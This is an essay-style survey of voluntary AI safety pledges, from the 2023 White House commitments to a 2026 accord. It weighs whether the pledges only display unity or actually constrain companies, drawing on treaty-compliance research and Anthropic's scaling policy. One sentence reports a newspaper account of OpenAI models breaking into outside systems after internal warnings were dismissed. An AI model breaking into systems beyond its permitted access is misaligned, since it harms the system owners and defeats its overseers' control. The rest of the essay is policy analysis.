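# Shared AI safety commitments as displays of unity and as constraints: what happens to them in a crisis

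## What shared AI safety commitments are, and what it means for one to constrain

A shared AI safety commitment, or pledge, is a public promise that several companies or states make together about how they will handle the dangers of artificial intelligence. Companies have promised, for example, to test their models before release and to hire outside auditors, while governments have mostly promised to cooperate.

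Almost all of these pledges are voluntary, and few come with a penalty, a monitor or a rule for deciding when the promise takes effect. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most efforts to manage AI risk remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have started to write some practices into law. A company might act differently because it signed a pledge, or it might sign to show that it belongs with the responsible firms and carry on as before. An outsider can hardly tell which is happening while the promise is easy to keep.

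### The main pledges so far

The series starts on 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House (White House, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023) contains the full text. The most important promise was to "red-team" new models, which means having testers attack a model to find out what harm it can do. The companies also agreed to protect their models' weights (the learned numbers that make a trained model work) and to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. Promises that mention particular models cover only those more powerful than anything on the market at the time, and the companies intended all the promises to last until regulation covered the same ground. Eight more companies, including Nvidia,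 IBM and Palantir, signed that September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple became the sixteenth signer in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024).

Governments produced their own text on 1 November 2023, at a summit in Bletchley Park, England. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries and the European Union had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which says that the most advanced AI carries serious risks and that states must work together on them. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes it as the first major international declaration on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. A narrower group met the next day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries,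 the European Union and leading AI companies as backers of a statement on testing models, but not China.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments came out of the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, the Middle East and Asia signed at first. A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models. Each signer promised to publish a safety framework, which describes the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The signers also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

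Later summit texts had less of this kind of detail. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries and international bodies endorsed a statement in favour of inclusive and sustainable AI. In New Delhi a year later, 86 countries and two international organizations signed a declaration in favour of secure and trustworthy AI that contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that critics found it too generic to protect anyone. The trade publication MeriTalk described a shift in emphasis since Bletchley toward voluntary, industry-led measures.

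The most recent pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that calls for layers of internal control and outside auditing. President Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In December the signers agreed on first deadlines, but the pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

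### Terms

Much of the vocabulary for discussing such promises comes from economics and political science. The ideas are familiar from ordinary life.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signal | An act that tells others something about the actor's intentions or allegiances | A shopkeeper hangs the local team's scarf in the window. |
| Constraint | The part of a commitment's effect that makes a signer act differently from how it would have acted without signing | A smoker who has told her friends that she is quitting turns down a cigarette she would otherwise have taken. |
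| Cheap talk | A statement that costs nothing to make and nothing to break | "We must have lunch sometime." |
| Costly signal | A statement or act that an insincere party would find too expensive to imitate | A roofer offers to fix any leak free for ten years, which a bad roofer could not afford to do. |
| Selection effect | Signers behave well because those who already meant to behave well are the ones who sign | Gym members are fitter than other people partly because fit people join gyms. |
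| Latent disagreement | A difference over what a shared text requires that stays hidden until someone must act on the text | Flatmates agree to keep the kitchen clean and learn, at the first greasy pan, that they meant different things. |
| Crisis test | An event that sharply raises the cost of keeping a commitment and forces signers to act or refuse | A friend who promised to help you move house learns that moving day is the day of the cup final. |
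| Conditional commitment | A promise that binds only if others act likewise or a stated event occurs | "I'll put in twenty if everyone else does." |
| Escape clause | A provision that lets a signer suspend an obligation under stated conditions without leaving the agreement | A gym contract lets an injured member stop paying until she recovers. |

Latent disagreement is probably the hardest of these to spot from outside, because a text that hides it looks just like one that everyone agrees on. In the 2023 White House commitments, for example, the companies agreed to release model weights "only when intended". Meta was then publishing the weights of some of its most advanced models for anyone to download, while most of the other signers kept theirs private and sometimes cited the danger of misuse. All seven could sign that phrase without changing anything. Ee and O'Brien noticed this at the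 time in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, and found a second gap of the same kind. The companies promised to red-team their models, but the text doesn't specify what happens to a launch when the red team finds something bad, so two signers could hold opposite views on that for years without finding out.

### Compliance and constraint

A pledge constrains a signer when the signer does something it would not have done without the pledge. A signer complies when it does what it promised, but this does not prove constraint, as people often assume, because the signer might have done the same thing anyway.

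One part of the Seoul pledge is a promise to publish a safety framework. Anthropic's public account of how it meets its voluntary commitments dates the first version of its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit. Anthropic was already complying with this part of the pledge when it signed, so the pledge cannot have caused the publication. The pledge may have made the policy harder to withdraw later, which would be a real constraint, but the evidence for that would have to come from a moment when Anthropic wanted to withdraw it. In December 2025 Anthropic published another safety framework, which it uses to comply with a California law, SB 53. The legal duty is enough to explain that document without the Seoul pledge.

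A pledge can also change what a company does even if the company breaks it. For example, a company might promise to have outsiders test every model, then have them test eight out of ten, when it would have had them test only five without the pledge.

A little notation makes the problem exact. Write *y*₁ for what a company does if it signs, and *y*₀ for what the same company would do if it did not. Constraint is the difference, *y*₁ − *y*₀. For a company that signed, nobody ever observes *y*₀. The tempting substitute is the conduct of companies that stayed out, but the gap between the two groups has two parts:

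average gap = (signers' *y*₁ − signers' *y*₀) + (signers' *y*₀ − non-signers' *y*₀)

The first bracket is the constraint. The second is the selection effect, the amount by which the signers would have behaved better anyway.

Suppose six of ten companies sign a pledge to commission outside tests. All six then commission the tests, as does one of the four that didn't sign. The gap is 100% against 25%, or 75 percentage points. If five of the six signers would have commissioned the tests anyway, the pledge changed what one of the six did. It accounts for about 17 points of the gap, and selection accounts for the other 58. A journalist who checked only whether signers kept their word would correctly report that they all did, but this wouldn't show how much the pledge had changed their behavior.

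Comparing a company's conduct before and after it signed avoids the selection problem, but too much else changes in the same months to isolate the effect of signing. Anthropic notes considerable overlap among the pledges it has joined, and it lists its outside evaluations under four of them, including the Seoul commitments and a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies. If it began a new kind of test, it would be hard to tell which of the four had caused the change, or whether any had.

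In the imagined world without the pledge, there might have been a law. Ee and O'Brien thought it an open question whether the 2023 commitments would help lead to regulation or block it. If a pledge persuades legislators to wait, its signers may end up freer than they would have been without it, and the constraint, in the notation above, would be negative.

This is why crises are informative. In quiet times the promised conduct is often easy and good for business, so sincere and insincere signers behave alike. When a crisis makes that conduct much harder, a signer that was only doing what suited it has a reason to stop. But this evidence can mislead, because a signer that keeps its promise may care about the goal enough that it never needed the promise. A signer that breaks its promise may still have been constrained by it for years, until keeping it became too hard.

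### The audiences of a pledge

A signature signals different things to different audiences, and regulators are the most obvious one. The companies that signed in 2023 described their promises as designed to advance a legal and policy regime for generative AI, and the White House called them a bridge to government action. A company that signs such a text might be hoping for a lighter law or asking for one that would bind its competitors too, and regulators can't tell which from the signature alone.

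The texts refer to the public more openly than to any other audience. "Trust" is one of the three headings of the 2023 commitments, and the section on red-teaming includes public confidence in AI among its reasons.

Rivals also read each other's pledges. A company that fears losing ground by being careful wants to know whether its competitors will be careful too, and a joint signing is one of the few occasions when they can tell each other so in public. Antitrust law makes them nervous about doing it in private. Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement of information sharing might ease that worry, and noted that four of the seven signers set up a joint industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement.

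Employees get less attention in the texts, but they know more than any outsider about whether their employer is keeping its commitments. Anthropic has an anonymous channel for staff to report suspected breaches of the safety commitments in its scaling policy. Basu recounts that on the day of the 2026 accord, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems. OpenAI's staff presumably read the accord with that report in mind.

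Before the 2023 announcement, American officials also consulted twenty governments about the commitments, including those of Japan, the United Kingdom, Kenya and Chile. At Bletchley, the fact that the United States and China signed the same statement was arguably bigger news than anything in its text.

Different audiences can interpret the same accord differently. After the 2026 signing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, stressed to reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety, and Basu interprets Sacks as treating the job as done.

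### Matters of degree

A pledge can be both a signal and a constraint, and even a voluntary promise can have some legal weight. The US Federal Trade Commission acts against companies that deceive consumers, and it has brought cases against firms that broke promises in their own privacy policies, so a company that flatly contradicts a public safety pledge takes some risk. The size of that risk depends on the officials in charge. Duball noticed that Trump did not include the commission when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors in AI.

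The same text can also both display unity and constrain the companies that sign it, and often some of its sentences constrain more than others. In 2023 the companies promised to build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, which any of them would have said in its advertising anyway. They also promised to offer rewards to outsiders who report flaws in their systems, and anyone can check whether a reward scheme exists.

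The two functions depend on each other. An insincere company has a reason not to sign a pledge that would seriously bind it, so the audience can learn something about a company's intentions from its signature. Everyone can sign a pledge that would bind nobody, and the audience then learns little except that the signers wanted to be seen signing. Even then, the audience may care a good deal about the show of allegiance. After the September signing, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expressed such allegiance by telling reporters that the developers were "moving together as one".

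There are three main views of what these pledges do. The first is that they mainly display unity: parties with opposed interests can stand together behind them because they require so little, and abandon them once keeping them means giving something up. The second is that they change behaviour even without penalties, because a public promise gives employees, journalists and competitors something specific to hold the signer to. The third is that the display is itself useful, because parties that have shown each other they see the same danger find it easier to act together later.

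## The view that shared pledges mainly display unity

People who hold this view can accept that AI companies keep most of their shared pledges, because a pledge that requires almost nothing is easy to keep. The arguments for this view come mostly from people who studied treaties and large organizations and weren't thinking about AI.

### Good compliance with easy promises

By the mid-1990s several scholars of international law had noticed that states keep most of their treaties, although hardly anyone punishes them for breaking one. They concluded that enforcement matters little, and that most breaches are accidents or misunderstandings that consultation and technical help can fix. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) rejected this conclusion in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, although they agreed that states usually comply.

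They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether a 75% cut in rehearsals has hurt her district's orchestras. She goes to fifteen concerts there and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, counts the mistakes, and finds similarly few in both. This shouldn't reassure her, because an orchestra that rehearses less can switch to easier music. The count means little until she knows what each orchestra played.

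States choose which treaties to join, and they can choose ones that are easy to keep. Downs and colleagues therefore look at the "depth of cooperation", meaning how far a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Depth is close to the *y*₁ − *y*₀ of the previous section, except that it measures what the treaty requires, not what states went on to do. If depth is near zero, perfect compliance is easy and doesn't show how states would treat a harder promise.

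A model of tariffs shows why shallow agreements might be common. Two countries each charge 100% tariffs and consider a treaty to cut them by equal amounts. Each gains from the other's cut, but would gain more by keeping its own tariff high while the other country cut. As the cuts get deeper, this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, so only the threat of retaliation keeps the countries from cheating. With the numbers Downs and colleagues chose, the threat of two rounds of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut deeper than about 37%. Countries that can't or won't punish each other have to settle for small cuts, which they will honour.

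The historical examples that proponents of this view collect mostly support it. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the Americans were building none, and it let the Soviets finish the ones they had started. Its successor, SALT II, left room for nuclear arsenals to grow by 50 to 70%. Most of the cuts credited to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, came before governments had ratified it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious, and its signers cheated. The United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons under a limit of 33,000, and Japan and Italy each built a cruiser about 20% heavier than announced.

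The treaties from the end of the Cold War fit this argument less well. One of them eliminated whole classes of missiles and another cut strategic warheads by about 40%, with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues acknowledge such agreements but reply that they may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept building weapons had gone. That may be right, but it depends heavily on a guess about *y*₀, what the states would have done without a treaty. Their argument is best taken as a warning against treating compliance as proof that a pledge changed behavior, since it can't establish that any particular pledge is empty.

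Some promises made to the White House in 2023 do look empty for some signers. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that the promise to protect model weights extended to companies that largely don't develop models. A company with no weights can keep that promise without doing anything.

### How a joint text loses content

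Suppose eleven countries, numbered from cleanest to dirtiest, pump waste into the same sea and want one limit for everyone. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, uses this case to explain an earlier model by Downs and colleagues, in which the members vote and the one in the middle gets its way. If only the five cleanest countries join, the limit is the one country 3 prefers. If all eleven join, it is the one country 6 prefers, which allows a good deal more pollution.

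Companies don't vote on a voluntary pledge, and a company that dislikes the text can refuse to sign it, which makes a weak pledge more likely. If the organizers of a pollution pledge want all eleven countries around a sea to sign, and none will give anything up, the limit has to be set at the heaviest polluter's present level. The other ten already pollute less than that, so every country complies from the first day without reducing its pollution.

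Numbers at least make the retreat visible. Words can lose their content without anyone having to lose an argument. Imagine five AI developers drafting a sentence about what they will do if a model turns out to help people make weapons:

1. One company proposes: "We will not release a model if outside testers find that it gives substantial help."
2. Another uses only its own staff as testers, so the drafters delete "outside".
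3. A company that thinks filters can make such a model safe enough to sell asks for "will not release without appropriate safeguards".
4. The next company publishes its model weights and can't control what happens to them afterwards. It accepts "appropriate" only if the word depends on the type of release.
5. The last company argues that a model does no new harm if a rival already sells one just as dangerous. "Substantial help" becomes "significant additional risk".

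The five companies all sign a promise to "apply safeguards appropriate to the type of release where testing identifies significant additional risk". Nobody lied, and each change to the wording had a sensible reason. But the final sentence is consistent with every company's existing policy, and those five policies still contradict each other. Nothing will force the signers to notice the contradictions until a test gives a bad result shortly before a launch.

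Real safety frameworks contain a lot of this language. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed twelve in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that most use phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps as serious as pausing development. The frameworks often don't make clear who would decide, and they often define thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without attaching anything measurable. Bargaining between signers can't fully explain the vagueness, because each company writes its own framework. Stelling and colleagues fairly allow that some of the discretion may be a practical response to technical uncertainty, but it still leaves outsiders unable to predict what a company will do.

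Leaving a hard question open can be a good way to reach agreement. Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes how this works in legal disputes. Judges with incompatible theories of free speech may still agree that a particular speaker should win, and on a narrow reason why. When they get stuck on an abstraction, they move to something more specific. Sunstein regards this as a source of social stability and a way for people to show each other respect.

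Signers of AI pledges usually agree on a general principle, such as that dangerous models need safeguards, and leave particular cases for later. Judges who did the same would not have decided the case before them. A crisis always involves a particular case, with one model, one test result and a launch date, and the signers have never agreed on what to do in one.

Gilligan raises a serious objection to the claim that more signers must mean less content. The eleven-country result depends on every country having to adopt the same limit. If members can promise different amounts, as they did under the Montreal Protocol, a reluctant country can join with a modest promise without anyone else having to weaken theirs. Bernauer et al. also use evidence from a large set of international agreements to question whether depth and participation conflict, and argue that depth has several dimensions.

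AI pledges have some of this flexibility. Wang and colleagues report that when the second group of companies joined in September 2023, the White House changed the standard of comparison from the best models on the market, used in July, to each company's own most advanced model. This arguably gave the pledges more content, because under the July wording a company well behind OpenAI could have signed and owed nothing on those points until it caught up. The Seoul signers likewise set their own limits on risk.

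In Gilligan's model, though, the countries bargain over a figure for each member, and each accepts a cut in exchange for cuts by the others. At Seoul the companies promised to choose their own figures later, so none had to give up anything in return for what its rivals gave up.

### Promises kept apart from daily work

A company might also sign a clear promise and then carry on as before. *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977) is the classic account of how this can happen without anyone planning it. Organizations adopt policies and departments partly because outsiders expect respectable organizations to have them, and they bring legitimacy and money whether or not they work. But a policy that suits outsiders often fits badly with the job, and enforcing it strictly would keep exposing the mismatch.

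Organizations let their formal structure diverge from their actual work, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers keep goals vague and measure what is easy to achieve. Hospitals, for example, count patients treated rather than patients cured. Managers also keep inspections light or ceremonial, because a real inspection would document the gap. Accreditors, trustees and government agencies tend to accept an organization's credentials at face value, since looking closely is more trouble.

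For an AI developer, decoupling would mean that one team writes the safety framework while another decides when to launch, and nobody checks whether the framework ever changed a launch date. The lack of outside checks is easy to see. Wang and colleagues note that nobody set up a way to monitor the 2023 commitments, and that the text has no criteria for deciding whether a company has met them.

Meyer and Rowan's theory has limits here because it concerns single organizations, not joint promises, and offers propositions for others to test. In their account, people who take part in displays of good faith often commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes, so they did not regard ceremony as fraud. Someone whose job is to write a safety framework may come to believe in it and raise objections at launch meetings.

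### Why a clean record predicts little

A simple rule connects these arguments to crises. Let *c* be what it costs a signer to keep a promise, *r* the reputational loss from breaking it, *p* the chance of getting caught and *s* the sanction that follows. The signer keeps the promise when

*c* ≤ *r* + *p*·*s*

Suppose a company has *r* = 5. Almost all AI pledges lack a sanction, so *s* is zero and the right-hand side is 5 however good the monitoring is. In calm times, keeping the promise might cost 2, perhaps for a few weeks of extra testing. In a crisis, when a rival is about to take the company's customers, the same weeks might cost 20.

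| Situation | Cost of keeping the promise | Cost of breaking it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm times, no sanction | 2 | 5 | The company keeps it. |
| Crisis, no sanction | 20 | 5 | The company breaks it. |
| Crisis, sanction of 60, 10% chance of getting caught | 20 | 5 + 6 = 11 | The company breaks it. |
| Crisis, sanction of 60, 50% chance of getting caught | 20 | 5 + 30 = 35 | The company keeps it. |

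Now add a second company with *r* = 25, whose customers chose it for its caution. It would keep the promise even in the crisis. Suppose an observer thinks a signer is equally likely to be either type, then watches it comply perfectly for ten years at a cost of 2. The observer should still put the odds at fifty-fifty, because both types would have complied. Only a test in which compliance costs more than 5 and no more than 25 can distinguish them, and no such test occurs in calm times.

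The numbers are invented, and real companies don't calculate like this. The rule also somewhat overstates the strength of pledges, since it treats the reputational loss as certain even when nobody finds out about the breach. In a crisis, the loss might shrink if every signer drops the promise in the same week, because none would look worse than its rivals. It might also grow, because the public is paying more attention.

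Low sanctions may be deliberate. Downs and colleagues suggest that politicians who sign trade treaties choose penalties high enough to stop constant cheating, but low enough so that they can still cheat when a recession makes protection politically advantageous. If AI developers think the same way, they have left out penalties on purpose, and drafting advice won't fix the omission.

### The charge that pledges forestall law

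Critics argue that even an empty display does harm, because a legislature that thinks an industry is regulating itself may decide not to regulate it.

The economics of this goes back to Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. The paper treats politics as something like a market, which consumers can enter by spending time and money on a campaign for a new law. An industry can keep them out by cleaning up a little in advance. Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 4. The public would campaign and gain 6 overall. But if firms first voluntarily did something worth 6, the law would add only another 4, which is no more than the campaign would cost, so the public would not campaign. The firms would then have provided 6 instead of the 10 the law would have required.

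Maxwell and colleagues then studied releases of toxic chemicals, using membership in conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. As membership grew, firms released less. This complicates both sides of the argument about pledges, because it suggests that firms restrain themselves to avoid regulation, but the restraint was real. The proxy is imperfect, because conservationists can embarrass a polluter without involving a legislature.

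In the made-up example the public isn't worse off, since it ends up with 6 either way. It loses if it overrates the pledge, for example by valuing a vague promise at 6 when it is worth 1, or if the restraint doesn't last. In these models firms behave well because a law might be coming, so a pledge that removes the threat also removes their reason to keep the pledge. By the time a crisis exposes this, the campaigners may have moved on.

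In experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found that relatively modest voluntary environmental programs by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. If that carries over to AI, a joint pledge holds off a law more effectively than the same promises made separately, and much of its effect comes from the show of unity itself. However, the experiments concerned environmental policy, and people may be harder to reassure about a technology they find frightening.

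The results of the model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* are more mixed, since the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. A few years' delay could matter a great deal in a field that changes monthly. But the delay may have a different cause. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, argues that governments may turn to weak voluntary agreements when political opposition has already made an environmental tax impossible. In that situation the pledge didn't block anything, because the alternative was nothing. Anyone who says that the 2023 commitments prevented an American AI law needs to show that Congress would otherwise have passed one, which is hard.

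### A shallow pledge as a first step

The main reply to these arguments is that serious agreements have to begin with easier ones. Parties that don't trust each other sign something easy, find that nothing terrible happens, and then sign something harder. Downs and colleagues concede that cooperation may begin with agreements that need little enforcement, but they doubt it can go much further without more enforcement.

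One of their own cases shows a weak agreement turning into a strong one. From 1954 governments limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and for more than twenty years tankers exceeded the limits many times over. In 1978 governments switched to requiring separate ballast tanks, which inspectors could check by looking, and port authorities could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate. A day's detention cost the operator about $20,000, and compliance became almost perfect. The stronger agreement took 24 years to arrive, and it worked because governments had found a rule that was easy to check and expensive to break.

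The negotiators of the Mediterranean Plan, an agreement to clean up the Mediterranean Sea, reached consensus by removing any meaningful restriction on dumping. By the mid-1990s, according to Downs and colleagues, pollution had increased and the plan was an embarrassing failure.

Research on trade agreements offers the reply some support. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups of states tend to reach shallow first agreements because their members want different things, but they expect follow-up deals not to have this handicap. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* raises the opposite possibility, that an agreement in the consensus-based world trade system could lose its effectiveness as it gains members. Downs and colleagues say they don't know whether states must sometimes choose between solving a problem and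 building a community.

On the day of the signing, a pledge that is a first step can look identical to one that is merely a display, because both are vague and signed with ceremony. They should differ later in several observable ways.

If shared pledges are meant to constrain, monitoring and penalties should grow as the promises get harder to keep. This happened in trade. Under the old rules, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used formal sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization made retaliation nearly automatic as its members took on deeper commitments. AI pledges that get longer and more ambitious while nobody gains the power to check them would look much more like display. The deadlines that followed the 2026 accord are slight evidence against the display view.

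The most telling evidence is probably how signers treat a proposed law, which lobbying records and testimony can show. Signers promised to follow the 2023 commitments until regulation arrived, but that promise doesn't show whether they wanted regulation. A company that meant the pledge as a first step should support a bill that makes the same promises compulsory, or at least object only to its details. A company that meant to forestall regulation will lobby against the bill and cite the pledge as the reason it is unnecessary.

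Revisions to the safety frameworks should also show whether commitments are getting stronger or weaker. Stelling and colleagues found that some had become weaker over time without a clear justification. This is evidence against the first-step reading, but it isn't decisive, because a company may drop a test after learning that it measures nothing useful. Companies could largely resolve this uncertainty by publishing a list of changes with a reason for each.

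The best evidence so far for the first-step reading is that the law has started to make the frameworks enforceable. Stelling and colleagues note that under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. For those companies, *s* is no longer zero. But it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation, and a prosecutor will struggle to prove that a company failed to do something it had promised to do only "as appropriate".

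## The view that pledges change behavior even without penalties

People who think voluntary pledges work can accept the last section's rule that a company keeps a promise as long as the cost of keeping it, *c*, doesn't exceed the reputational loss from breaking it, *r*, plus any expected sanction. They disagree about *r*, because they think a company raises it by making the promise.

Suppose a company would lose $1 million through damage to its reputation if it stopped using outside testers, but $5 million if it had publicly promised to use them. If the testers cost $3 million, the company keeps them only if it made the promise. The promise is then a constraint in the strict sense, because it changes what the company does even without a fine.

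### Reputation

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways a leader can make other states believe a threat or commitment. The leader can sink costs by spending money up front, for example to mobilize troops, or tie hands by creating a situation in which the public at home will punish the leader for backing down later.

An AI company can sink costs by spending heavily to guard its model weights, or tie its hands by publishing a commitment such as Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which pledges not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Tying hands requires almost nothing up front, so it is easy to mistake for an empty promise.

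The Seoul pledge gave critics an unusually clear standard, because the signers promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris. Wildeford reports in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 all released frameworks around the time of that summit, and Google DeepMind updated its own. Each might have written one eventually, but the deadline probably explains why they all finished at about the same time. Other signers missed the deadline. By December 2025 twenty companies had signed and twelve had published a policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so the embarrassment of missing the deadline was evidently not enough to make the rest publish.

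Wildeford stresses that reputation only changes behavior if people are watching. In 2018, after employees protested against a military project, Google announced that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. By 2021 it had taken a large contract with Israel, which suggested it was moving back toward national security work. It removed the promise in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics.

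### The dispute over a monetary treaty

The best evidence on whether a promise can bind without penalties comes from international finance. Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) may choose to accept Article VIII of its treaty, which obliges a government to let people obtain foreign currency for imports, interest payments and other current transactions. Governments that run short of foreign currency are tempted to ration it. A country can't withdraw its acceptance, but the IMF rarely punishes one that breaks the rule.

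Simmons (2000), in *International Law and State Behavior*, argues that accepting the IMF's Article VIII discourages governments from restricting current account payments, even without penalties. The article sets a clear written standard, and regular consultations with IMF staff make breaches visible. It also gives investors and traders grounds for complaint, and they can take their business to another country.

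Simmons tested this on 133 countries between 1967 and 1997, controlling for trade shocks, growth, currency reserves and the time since each country last had restrictions. A country that had not accepted Article VIII had an estimated 87% chance of imposing restrictions, against 69% for an otherwise identical country that had. The gap peaked at about 27 percentage points two years after a country lifted its restrictions and had almost disappeared by six years.

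Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used the same data and objected that signers already differed from non-signers before they signed. IMF staff usually urged a country to accept the article only after it had removed most of its restrictions. In the raw data, non-signers had restrictions in 76% of yearly observations and signers in 26%. But among countries that later signed, the share with restrictions had already fallen from 70% to 31% in roughly the four years before signing.

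Controlling for the economy doesn't solve this, because no dataset records how determined a government is to open up. Von Stein therefore estimated three equations together: one for whether a country signs, one for whether signers restrict, and one for whether non-signers do. The model allows the unexplained parts of signing and later conduct to be correlated. If countries that sign for no measurable reason also behave unusually well for no measurable reason, that good behavior is attributed to a hidden cause such as political will rather than to the treaty.

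The correlation was strong among signers. After the model accounted for it, signing cut the chance of restrictions by 13 percentage points in the first year after a country lifted them, and by almost nothing after that. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens countries, because qualifying is hard and a signature therefore gives investors accurate information about the country. If that's right, it is a bad sign for AI pledges, which companies can usually join without qualifying for anything.

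*The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins 2005), a reply in the same journal issue, argues that a treaty can screen and constrain at once. Only governments that expect to comply will sign, but they still face bad years, and having signed gives them a reason to keep complying. A government may also start complying before it signs because it plans to sign, in which case von Stein's method subtracts part of the treaty's effect. Von Stein had anticipated this point, noting that countries complied best in the year they signed and then slipped a little, which is odd if they were worried about their reputation as signers.

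Simmons and Hopkins also reran von Stein's model without its correction for hidden causes. The estimated effect rose only from about 10 points to 14 in the first year, and from 13 to 16 in the second. Most of the fall from Simmons's 27 points therefore came from other modelling choices, especially how to account for the time since a country's last restrictions. This is a problem for both sides, because selection on hidden causes wasn't the main reason for the fall, and Simmons's higher figure depended on a technical choice that a reasonable person could have made differently.

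They then used matching, which compares each signer with a similar non-signer. For each of 66 six-year periods in which a country signed in the fifth year, they searched 1,634 periods without a signature for one with the same record of restrictions over the first four years and a similar estimated likelihood of signing. They added rough measures of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. Between 42 and 47 signers had a good match, depending on how they filled gaps in the data. In the year after signing, signers were 24.2 percentage points less likely to have restrictions than their matches (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

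That interval is very wide, and matching can't rule out a hidden difference between the matched countries, as Simmons and Hopkins admit. Still, all three papers found some effect soon after a country lifted its restrictions, and they differ mostly on its size and how long it lasted. Even by the largest estimate, the treaty accounts for only about half of the raw 50-point gap between signers and non-signers. Article VIII is also permanent, legally binding and backed by regular consultations. A voluntary AI pledge has none of those features, so it should probably have less effect.

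### Mandates inside the company

A promise can also change *c*, by getting a company to build safeguards that are then easy to keep. Anthropic (2026) made this claim when it announced the third version of its scaling policy, which replaced some of its firmest commitments. It had hoped the policy would be an "internal forcing function" that pushed the company to do work it might otherwise put off, and it counts this among the policy's successes.

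Its main example is ASL-3, a set of safeguards the policy required for models that might help people of modest means make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says it developed better classifiers to comply, which are programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. The company activated the safeguards in May 2025.

Karnofsky (2026), who helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and led the 2026 revision at Anthropic, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* how this worked from inside. Blocking dangerous requests reliably took more than good research. Engineers had to fit the classifiers into the systems that serve customers and keep them cheap to run. Somebody had to deal with customers whose harmless requests got blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure other companies selling access to the model applied the same rules. These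 jobs belonged to teams with different bosses and views of the danger.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave one person, the Responsible Scaling Officer, a mandate to coordinate work on safeguards. It also set a deadline for that work, since a model that needed the safeguards was not supposed to launch without them. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have reached the same level of protection without a very similar policy. After the company published a report on its safeguards, staff who wanted to loosen one often heard that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

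Karnofsky thinks the policy changed behavior mainly because everyone at the company knew that the goal was public and that the leadership supported it. He doubts that the threat of halting development was the main reason. If he's right, the case for voluntary pledges is a good deal stronger, because any company can create those conditions without a regulator.

The same account includes some failures. Staff disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it meant stopping even a skilled employee with authorized access from stealing the model weights, while others thought it meant much less. This latent disagreement existed even within the single company that wrote the promise. Karnofsky also worries that the standard drew effort toward a few conspicuous measures and away from dull, general security work.

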